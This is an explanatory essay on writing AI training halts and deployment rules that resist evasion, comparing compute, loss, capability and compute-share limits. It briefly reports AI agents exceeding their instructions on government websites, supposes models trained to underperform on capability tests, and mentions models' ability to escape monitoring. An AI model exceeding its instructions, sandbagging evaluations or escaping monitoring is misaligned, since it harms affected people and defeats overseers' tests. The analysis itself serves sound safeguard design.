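# Anti-circumvention drafting for rules on halting and deploying AI systems

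## What the rules must stop, and how such rules are avoided

Anti-circumvention drafting means writing a rule so that people cannot follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Tax authorities and customs services have long practiced it. It is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where halts and deployment controls badly need it. A halt is a binding decision that temporarily stops specified AI development activities. Deployment means using a model for its intended work, whether inside or outside the organization that developed it.

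Halts came under active discussion in September 2026, when the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) responds by asking which identifiable person can stop a training run or a deployment. It argues that a stop authority nobody has ever used or tested is only a claim. Drafters also have to worry that people under a stop order may continue the work under another name.

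### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to make the correct fragment more likely. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting weights further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

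The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The figure 10^27 FLOP, which recurs below, is a billion billion billion operations. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a break, would need about 116 days to complete them.

A training run is one continuous computation that changes a model's weights. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not destroy months of work. Training can stop at a checkpoint and resume from it later, on other machines or under another project name, without losing progress. A model's lineage is the model and the earlier models and checkpoints from which its weights descend. A developer can also transfer abilities between models by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model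 is often much smaller, and its weights need not descend from the stronger model's.

Outsiders use a finished model through products and paid APIs, or download its weights. The developer can also use it for real work of its own, such as research on the next model. This is internal deployment, and outsiders may not notice it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single government-led project in the United States, places decision gates before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal deployment, and before each grant of further access to systems, data or computing power. (The proposal calls these gates "checkpoints", a term that elsewhere can mean saved weights.) The gates are needed because the work has no natural breaks. Engineers who are testing a model on Monday may be relying on it to write their code by Friday, without anyone having to decide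 to deploy it.

### A laboratory with several owners

Some proposals would put frontier development into one laboratory under several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is unusually specific and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan borrows heavily from Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that set up a communications satellite system. The proposed project would have nine founding states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

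Votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52% and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", a status that depends on not training frontier models without permission, and offers the remaining 23% to later members. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. Most decisions pass by simple majority. For major decisions, the main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

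That discrepancy could decide who controls deployment. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the laboratory then counted votes among countries only, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It could then pass the treaty's test alone, whereas under the main text it would still need five other founders.

The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, releasing weights, choosing the contractor and amending the treaty. Pausing training is not on the list, so a simple majority decides it by default, and the United States could order or refuse a pause by itself. The list also includes "enforcement" of the organisation's agreements, so a stop order against a contractor that had broken the safety policy might need a two-thirds majority, while an identical order issued as routine management might need only a simple majority. A pause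 could also happen without a vote, because the plan gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches on the data centres. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text, Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept this. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress, and a finished treaty would presumably close some of these gaps.

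In Forethought's plan, the gap between the vote to pause and the vote to deploy may be an accident of how the list was written, but other designers include such a gap on purpose. Under *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, and longer pauses would need more senior sign-off, but the board would need a supermajority to deploy a new model internally or to resume training. The bylaws sketched in *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) let more than 33% of a project's governing body pause the work, or one person where safety is critical. Stopping the work takes more than 50%, and winding it down takes more than 66%. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how participants might govern AI agents, requires κ_start ≥ κ_halt ≥ 0, meaning that the margin of support needed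 to start an activity must be at least as large as the margin needed to halt it.

The case for a lower bar for halting than for deploying is that a mistaken pause wastes time, while a mistaken deployment may be impossible to undo. The argument is weaker if a rival gains ground during the pause, so states that want speed will not see a low bar for halting as harmless. States therefore end up bargaining over the rule, as they usually do in international bodies. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey that relies on conversations with language models, reports that important decisions under Intelsat's interim rules needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, falling to 8.5% after 60 days. The Americans needed some European support to reach the higher figure but none to reach the lower one.

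### The running example

The example used throughout is an invented laboratory whose member states cast 100 votes. A halt on training any model above 10^27 FLOP needs 40 votes, deployment needs 70, and all other business needs 51. A halt binds for the period stated in the vote, because otherwise members holding the other 60 votes could lift it the next morning.

Suppose states with 60 votes want speed and states with 40 want caution. The fast camp can pass a budget, but it cannot prevent a halt or deploy a model. The cautious camp can stop large training runs and block deployments, but loses every ordinary vote. Each side therefore gains by moving a decision into a class where it has enough votes to prevail.

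| What happens | Accurate description | Votes | Convenient description | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's engineers use a new model to build its successor | Internal deployment | 70 to approve | "Extended testing" | 51, or no vote |
| During a halt, a team trains a model on past 10^27 FLOP | Halted training | Forbidden | "Maintenance" | 51, or no vote |
| The laboratory orders chips for the year after the halt | Ordinary budget | 51 to approve | "Preparation for training", barred by the halt | 40 to block |
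| Evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities | Testing | 51, or no vote | "Deployment" | 31 to block |

A cautious minority can also evade the rules, as in the last two rows. These cases are easy to overlook because most writing about evasion assumes that the developer is evading. Under the 33% and 50% bylaws described above, a minority that could never win a vote to stop a project could pause it every month for years. Such overreach is harmful even by the cautious side's own standards, because a board that treats safety tests as deployments will get fewer safety tests.

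Members of the United Nations have fought over how to classify questions, because the classification determines which voting rule applies. In 1961 the General Assembly voted 61 to 34 that who represented China was an "important" question, so any change would need a two-thirds majority. Classifying the question took only a simple majority, and the 61 votes were 64% of those cast, less than the two-thirds then required for a change. In 1956, during the Suez crisis, Britain and France voted in the Security Council against calling an emergency session of the Assembly. Either could have vetoed a resolution on the substance, but the call counted as procedural, so no veto applied and it passed by seven votes to two.

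An example involving AI law itself comes from the United States Senate in June 2025, after the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Opponents in the Senate can usually require a bill to get 60 of 100 votes. A budget bill needs only a bare majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps unrelated matters out of it. Senate sponsors rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) reports that this helped it get a favourable opinion from the parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules. The ruling meant the provision did not need 60 votes, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025).

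The parliamentarian then reopened the review. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports that the second approval held only if the condition applied to $500 million of new money and left the existing $42 billion programme alone. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that the sponsors had meanwhile renamed their moratorium a "temporary pause", and that the Senate eventually voted to remove it. The new wording got the measure through the procedural review but won over few opponents. The sponsors also had to satisfy the parliamentarian, who was outside the contest and cared how much money the condition affected. In the invented laboratory, nobody yet holds that job, and if the board decides classifications by ordinary vote, the fast camp's 60 votes will decide every one.

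### Relabeling, slicing and substitution

Relabeling means describing a covered activity as something the rule does not cover. For example, a team under the halt might resume a large run from its last checkpoint and log it as fault recovery. Another team might file capabilities work, which makes models more able, under safety research. The label may be partly true, because a run that repairs a fault can also improve the model.

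Slicing means dividing one activity into parts that each stay below the rule's limit. The laboratory wants a model that takes 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train, so it schedules three runs of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's final checkpoint. If the halt applies only to "a training run", every run complies, yet the final weights are the product of the full 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A better definition of training would not help, because each run is already described accurately. The rule fails because it counts each run's compute separately instead of adding the runs together.

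Substitution means using a method the rule does not count to reach the result the rule was meant to prevent. The laboratory already has a model that it trained above the limit before the halt. It can distil that model into a new one for 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new model will be close in ability and far cheaper to run. It can also leave the old model's weights unchanged and run it for longer on each problem. In either case the laboratory has not mislabeled or divided anything, and an accurate log would show full compliance. Substitution is the hardest of these for a drafter to foresee, because new methods keep appearing after the rule is in force.

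Real schemes often mix them. A laboratory might distil a model in two halves and call both halves an evaluation.

### Breach, planning and the ground between

A team that starts a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP during the halt has plainly breached it, whether it acts openly or doctors the logs to hide the run. But a laboratory that hears of the halt and spends the year training a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model for hospitals is plainly engaged in lawful planning, because the limit allows a run of that size. If the board objects to such runs, it should have set a lower limit.

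Lawyers use the word avoision for what lies between them. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a paper on the European Union's AI Act, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply it to conduct that complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent, and benefits whoever does it. Bringing a system into compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 by some estimates, while fines for breaking it reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has good reason to look for a way out of the duties that doesn't break the law. In a joint laboratory, the fast camp could benefit by calling a deployment "testing", because it would not have to find ten more votes.

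Yew and colleagues classify avoision by the part of the law it targets. Some avoision targets the law's scope, so that the law does not apply at all. When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that fell outside the definition. Similarly, a laboratory could improve an existing model with better software tools and instructions and correctly say that no training took place.

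Firms can also exploit exemptions. The AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and the text does not clearly exclude commercial research from this exemption. A firm can move work into its research arm knowing that some of the results will probably end up in products. Japan's whaling for "research" is the best-known precedent.

In the remaining tier, the law applies, but the activity falls into a category with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the heavier duties of its provider. To avoid them, a company may steer the model with prompts instead of changing its weights, and argue that this is not a substantial modification. Other examples are distilling a model to below the Act's compute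 threshold and calling a deployment a test.

The tiers make a good checklist for someone reading a draft, because each concerns a different part of the text: the definitions, the carve-outs and the boundaries between classes. They are weaker evidence of what developers do. Yew and colleagues offer most of their AI examples as hypotheses, supported by analogy with other fields, because the Act was too new for much documented avoision. They add that courts may interpret the text in ways that close some of the gaps, and that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. A laboratory that responded to a halt by finding a safer way to do the same research would be an example of such innovation.

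### Precise rules and broad standards

A drafter can write the halt as a precise rule, such as "no training of any model above 10^27 FLOP", or as a broad standard, such as "no activity that substantially increases the capability of the laboratory's models". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the classic economic treatment of this choice, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Typically, rules cost more to create and standards cost more to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator looking back. People are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

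An engineer can check a planned run against the rule in a minute, but this precision mainly helps the side that wants to stay just under the limit. The rule also misclassifies some runs near the limit, since it forbids a harmless weather model at 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and permits a dangerous run at 9 × 10^26 that uses a better algorithm. The standard handles both cases sensibly, and it catches the sliced run and the distilled model too. But nobody can be sure beforehand what "substantially" covers, and this vagueness mainly helps the side that wants to stretch the standard. In a company the uncertainty mostly causes delay, but in a laboratory with unequal voting thresholds states will fight over it, because those with 40 votes will read the word broadly and those with 60 will read it narrowly.

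Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule with forty exceptions is still a rule, so drafters who respond to each new workaround by adding another specific provision end up with a more complicated rule and more boundaries to exploit.

A rule takes work once, when it is written, while a standard takes work every time it is applied, which gives some guidance on where to use each. A large laboratory may start thousands of small computing jobs in a week and only a few frontier runs in a year. It can judge each frontier run carefully, but the small jobs need a numerical limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a halt that uses both forms. A coalition led by the United States and China would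 cap the scale of training in FLOP and verify the cap by tracking chips. The agreement would also restrict "dangerous AI research", and counting chips cannot settle what that phrase covers. Current, safe applications would keep running.

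## Choosing a measure that is hard to game

A halt written as a precise rule needs a quantity to limit, and the choice of quantity largely determines how people will get around the rule. Drafters have five main candidates: the compute that goes into each model, the model's pre-training loss (a score for how well it predicts text), its measured capability, the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities work, and the developer itself, regulated as a whole regardless of what it is training. All five are proxies for roughly how dangerous the next model will be, which nobody can measure directly. Once engineers know the limit, they can design to stay within it, and the best-documented case of this concerns chips.

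### The chips Nvidia built to fit an export rule

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips that train large models. The rule covered a chip only if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then its standard training chip, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

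Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by selling chips that met only one of the two conditions. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second and the same processing score. In 2023 it did the same with the much faster H100, which scores about 15,800. The resulting chip, the H800, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 but kept the H100's speed at the arithmetic that training needs. Officials had included the transfer condition because thousands of chips working on one model must exchange data constantly. But engineers can rearrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

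In October 2023 the department replaced the criterion and dropped the transfer rate. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the performance score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The A800 and H800 both needed a licence under the first test. Without the second test, a buyer could have avoided the licence requirement by replacing one chip scoring 4,992 with three small ones scoring 1,664 each. If each small chip had 250 square millimetres of silicon, its density would be about 6.7 and it would need a licence.

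Below those limits the rule set a lower tier, where exporters had to notify the government before shipping. A chip fell into this tier if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368 on about 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9, so it met neither test. The rule did not count transfer rate or memory speed, and the H20 had the H100's full transfer rate and faster memory. Memory speed matters most when running a finished model, because the chip must read the weights again for each piece of text it produces.

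In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory or transfer bandwidth, then relented that summer. A rule of January 2026 allowed case-by-case approval for chips scoring below 21,000 with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This was mainly a decision to allow more sales, since it opened the way for the H200, a stronger chip than the ones the 2023 rule had blocked. But it also made memory bandwidth one of the criteria in the rules, a little over three years after the first rule.

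### Compute per model

Training compute is the usual trigger in AI law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither rule attaches duties to the compute used to run a model after training.

Training compute is a popular measure because it is easy to check. The research group Epoch AI, in an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, points out that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that the figure measures the same thing at every company. The measure also applies before the model exists, so the board can stop a run on its first day without waiting for it to finish.

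Training compute measures the effort put into a model, which is becoming a less reliable guide to the model's ability. When the AI Act was drafted, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Epoch AI contrasts that with OpenAI's o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o by further reinforcement learning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, for extra training compute that was likely under 10% of the original. The o1 score also reflects longer thinking on each question. In the invented laboratory, a team could pre-train with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, add a tenth as much in reinforcement learning, and finish at 9.9 × 10^26 with a far better model without breaching the halt.

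Distillation reduces the counted compute even further if the rule counts only the new model's own training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's compute. A developer can also use less compute in training and more when the model runs. Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length.

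A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated even if no one uses these tricks. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, and in many cases far less. The statement appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The running example's halt at 10^27 FLOP would not have covered those runs. That figure keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real board would need a much lower one and a way to lower it again without a treaty amendment. Aggregation rules address the separate problem of counting compute across several runs.

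### Limits on pre-training loss

One answer to the efficiency problem is to limit what pre-training achieves instead of the resources it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and argued for using them as a shared measure.

To compute the loss, an evaluator shows the model text it has not trained on. At each token (a word or fragment of a word), the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where models began to solve open mathematical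 problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and stay above each one until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. A loss limit automatically accounts for better algorithms, so a commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to a limit on raw compute. It is harder to judge when a developer will reach a given loss limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the evaluator METR, estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year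 since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes almost three years at the first rate and under five months at the second.

Developers normally want this score to look good, but a limit on it gives them a reason to make it look bad, which is easy to do. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters from the AI Futures Project, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns the letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once. The forecasters worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as training the model to predict several tokens at a time or altering how it divides text into tokens.

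Even honest scores are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character removes that distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fairly easily assemble one test set for everyone. Checking a loss limit properly therefore requires a secret shared text, access to the unfinished model, and auditors who can read the training code. Checking a compute limit requires less, but these checks are feasible for a laboratory with only a few frontier runs a year.

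### Effort moves to reinforcement learning

Better auditing does not prevent substitution. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and objected that loss is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the evidence, which compares models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and scores 127, while OpenAI's later model o3 has a loss of about 0.902 and scores 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have almost identical loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

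Ranking models by loss can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, clearly better than o3's, but scored only 137. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan predicts that if a rule caps pre-training alone, developers will put more into reinforcement learning, and that this may be the more dangerous path. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with graders), and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence from the company that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The scores show that reinforcement learning can add a great deal at constant loss. No such cap has existed, so it is unknown how far companies would shift their spending under one, but the incentive is plain enough that a drafter should assume they would. Lorica (2026), in *The Case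 Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

The AI Futures Project shares part of this worry but still supports the cap. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could already turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also expect an overhang, meaning progress that developers accumulate during a restriction and release all at once when it ends or someone breaks it. But they see the gap in coverage as a reason to add limits later, and they think an imperfect standard is a better start than none. This is persuasive for companies that have no agreement. But the members of a joint laboratory writing its first halt can choose a wider measure from the start, and they may have to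 renegotiate if they choose a narrow one and later want to widen it.

### Limiting measured capability

A limit on tested ability would have caught o3. Such a limit comes closest to what a cautious board cares about, and it applies whether the ability came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation. If evaluators test the model with the software tools it will use, the result also reflects what those tools add. Epoch AI notes that tools can raise performance considerably without further training.

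Testing a model's capabilities well is difficult, though. Evaluators need a large stock of unpublished tasks, and they have to try hard to draw out the model's best performance. A careless test gives a low score, which a developer facing a limit would prefer. The developer could also train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test, or delay the final round of post-training until the evaluators have finished. And evaluators can't test a model until someone has trained it, by which time the weights exist and outsiders or the developer's own staff can copy them.

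A single capability score also hides differences that matter to safety. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall ability after training, ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A board of states would take some time to agree on tests for the last two, and states that want faster AI development would have an incentive to let the talks drag on.

### The scope of two halts in 2026

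Two companies halted some of their own training in 2026, but the scope of their halts differed considerably. OpenAI acted in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026, Associated Press) reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The Rupture Brief reports that two of the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later said the pause covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models.

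That scope is broad, because "training" includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. It contains no number, and OpenAI decided both which models were the latest and when it was confident. Stopping evaluation may have made sense here, because the company was worried about how its agents behaved while running. It would be odd in a general rule, because a joint laboratory that copied the wording would lose the tests it needed to decide whether to resume.

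Anthropic's halt in November, one of a set of voluntary measures, was narrower. It delayed one pre-training run by six weeks and let other research continue. The narrow scope was presumably deliberate, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect, and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later.

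The estimated delay from the six-week halt was only a few days because the company stopped one use of its computers and left the others running. Researchers could keep testing algorithms and improving existing models, then use what they had learned when the delayed run began. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay, and any such forecast depends on contestable assumptions about what drives progress. Even five times the estimate would be about two weeks. A board should ask for this kind of estimate before voting for a six-week halt, because its members will argue over the length of the halt when its scope may matter more.

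### The share of compute spent on capabilities work

The AI Futures Project's own proposal targets compute, which nearly all these activities need. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would have each company disclose how it divides its compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and cap the share used for capabilities research and development. In their example disclosure, capabilities work takes 64% of the company's compute, serving customers takes 19%, research without capability effects takes 4%, classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, and 7% is idle. They propose capping capabilities work at 15%.

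For a company with a million identical chips, that means cutting the number used for capabilities work from 640,000 to 150,000. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid series of improvements driven by AI doing AI research) by a year if it began in January 2027. They say they are not very confident in any given detail, and that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent disaster unless a more durable policy followed.

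Such a cap appeals to drafters because companies gain little by switching methods. A company that moves from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or from reinforcement learning to distillation, stays in the same category and uses up the same allowance. The category also includes small experiments, generating training data, and running models internally to help with any of this. Anthropic's six-week delay would hardly have counted as a reduction under such a cap unless the chips it freed had gone to something other than research.

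A developer can get around a percentage limit, however, by enlarging the total. A company that grows from one million chips to 4.3 million and gives the new ones to customers can put 640,000 on capabilities work again and still report 15%. It might also count idle or obsolete chips in the total. Larsen and Dean would convert all chips to a common unit, which keeps obsolete chips from inflating the total. A drafter can keep growth from raising the limit by setting it as a fixed number of chip-hours for the period of the halt. A fixed limit also suits a joint laboratory better, because 15% would be much harsher for a laboratory with few customers than for a company with millions.

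Developers could still get around the limit by using more efficient algorithms or by relabeling capabilities work as safety research. Better algorithms let them do more with each permitted chip-hour, though slowing the experiments should also slow the discovery of those algorithms. To prevent relabeling, Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, including mixed work. They admit that there are many edge cases and leave the boundary to more detailed definitions.

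Checking takes a lot of work at first. The company has to log every job with its user, chip type and running time, sort the jobs using a mixture of AI and human judgement, and open the records to the auditor. Part of that work may happen without any treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports three measurements of the company, including compute allocation, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

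### Regulating the whole developer

Epoch AI briefly suggests another way to avoid the measurement problem: regulating organisations. Such a rule applies to a developer because of its size or record, and covers whatever that developer does. Most of the information needed, such as revenue, research spending and the number of chips owned or rented, is already in the developer's accounts. Changing the training method does not alter these figures.

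People can get round such a rule by changing the organisation. They can move a team into a new company, hire a contractor just below the size limit, or buy a finished model from one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, addresses part of this by counting affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's own. To be a "large frontier developer", a company must both have revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A very rich company that kept all its models below 10^26 would therefore fall outside the category, and McCandlish's disclosure makes such a company plausible.

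Work halted at the invented laboratory could most obviously continue at the contractor that runs the computers or at the member states' national laboratories. If the halt binds only "the laboratory", a member can call its seconded engineers home and continue there with the same methods. The rule should therefore name contractors and the members' own programmes. But a list of who is bound doesn't specify what they must stop doing, so developer-based regulation has to be combined with one of the other measures.

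### How to choose, and when to write "or"

A drafter can test each candidate measure by asking a competent engineer for the easiest way to lower the reading, and then asking how much dangerous capability would be lost as a result. Nvidia cut the A100's transfer rate by a third without reducing its arithmetic performance. A developer might worsen a model's loss score by changing the tokens, without losing any capability. But to lower a count of chip-hours spent on capabilities work, a developer has to take chips off the work or falsify the records, and falsifying records is an ordinary breach that auditors and courts know how to handle. Chip-hours are therefore the best single measure of the five for a halt meant to slow progress as a whole, provided that the members will pay for the logging.

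When no single measure is good enough and a rule combines two, the choice between "and" and "or" matters a great deal. For the models in Kaplan's comparison, suppose that one hypothetical limit forbids a loss below 0.89 and another forbids a capability score above 140.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Loss limit alone | Capability limit alone | Joined by "or" | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
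| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |

The two limits stop nothing when they are joined by "and", although either one alone would have stopped something. The 2022 export rule had the same defect. "And" belongs in exemptions, where it narrows the favoured class. The January 2026 rule, for example, reserves easier licensing for chips below both limits.

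Joining two limits with "or", so that exceeding either one triggers the rule, is useful when a trick that lowers one measurement doesn't lower the other. Compute and tested capability make a good pair. Distillation reduces the compute but leaves the test score high, and a developer that coaches a model to fail the test has still used the compute. Two versions of the same measure, such as loss on two sets of code, add little because one trick will often beat both. Each extra limit also stops some harmless work, a tradeoff that may suit the cautious states. A noisy test is particularly risky in such a rule because one falsely high reading is enough to stop a run.

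For the hypothetical laboratory, the halt might forbid its teams and contractors to train any model above 10^27 FLOP, or to continue training any model that outside evaluators score above the best model the laboratory had on the date of the vote. The compute limit is very easy to apply and can stop a very large run before it starts. Most of the halt's effect would come from the second limit, which requires tests at regular intervals during training. The rule must also include a margin for error, so that one lucky test result does not end a month of permitted research.

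## Adding together training that has been split

The effect of a 10^27 FLOP limit on "any model" depends on how the board counts a model's compute. If the board counts each run separately, a team can stay under the limit by splitting one large run into several small ones. An aggregation rule adds such runs together before the board compares the total with the limit.

The drafter of an aggregation rule must decide which links between two training runs require them to be counted together, how far back to count, which computing to include, and how to avoid counting the same work twice. AI laws settle these points only in part. Export control, banking and merger law contain older rules on them, some of which have been tested in court.

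### Which links join two runs

The clearest link between training runs is shared weights. If one run starts from a checkpoint that another run saved, its result includes the earlier training, no matter who ran it or what they called it. Training logs normally record the starting checkpoint, and an auditor can compare the weights directly. Shared weights also link training spread over many sites, because machines that update the same weights are carrying out one run.

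Shared data is a looser link between models than shared weights, but a rule that covers only weights misses distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. A sensible rule also counts shared data, but only if the data is private and was generated by one of the developer's own models. If any shared data counted, almost every language model would be linked to every other, since most of them learn from the same public web pages.

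Shared control means that one organisation directs both runs. If a rule used this link alone, a limit per model would become a limit on all of the laboratory's training, which is a different policy. Control is more useful for deciding whose runs to add once weights or data have linked them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer to include legal entities in formal partnership, so that partners cannot pass a partly trained model between them and each report only part of the compute. For the invented laboratory, that definition would cover the contractor but perhaps not the members' own national laboratories, which may have no contract with it.

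A shared-purpose test would add together two runs that have nothing in common except a plan, such as runs for two specialist models that one team builds to work as a single system. This test covers the most cases, but shared purpose is the hardest link to prove, so the test is better as a backstop than as the main test.

### The compute of a lineage

A formula for the compute behind a model m can combine the links through weights and data:

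C(m) = Σ T_r + Σ S_d + θ · Σ T_q

- The first sum covers every training run r from which m's weights descend, including the latest. T_r is the FLOP used in that run, up to the checkpoint from which the next run started.
- The second sum covers every private dataset d that a model generated for those runs. S_d is the FLOP spent generating it.
- The third sum covers the training runs q behind any teacher model used for distillation, except runs already in the first sum. T_q is the FLOP used in each.
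- θ is a number from 0 to 1, the share of the teacher's compute that the rule counts.

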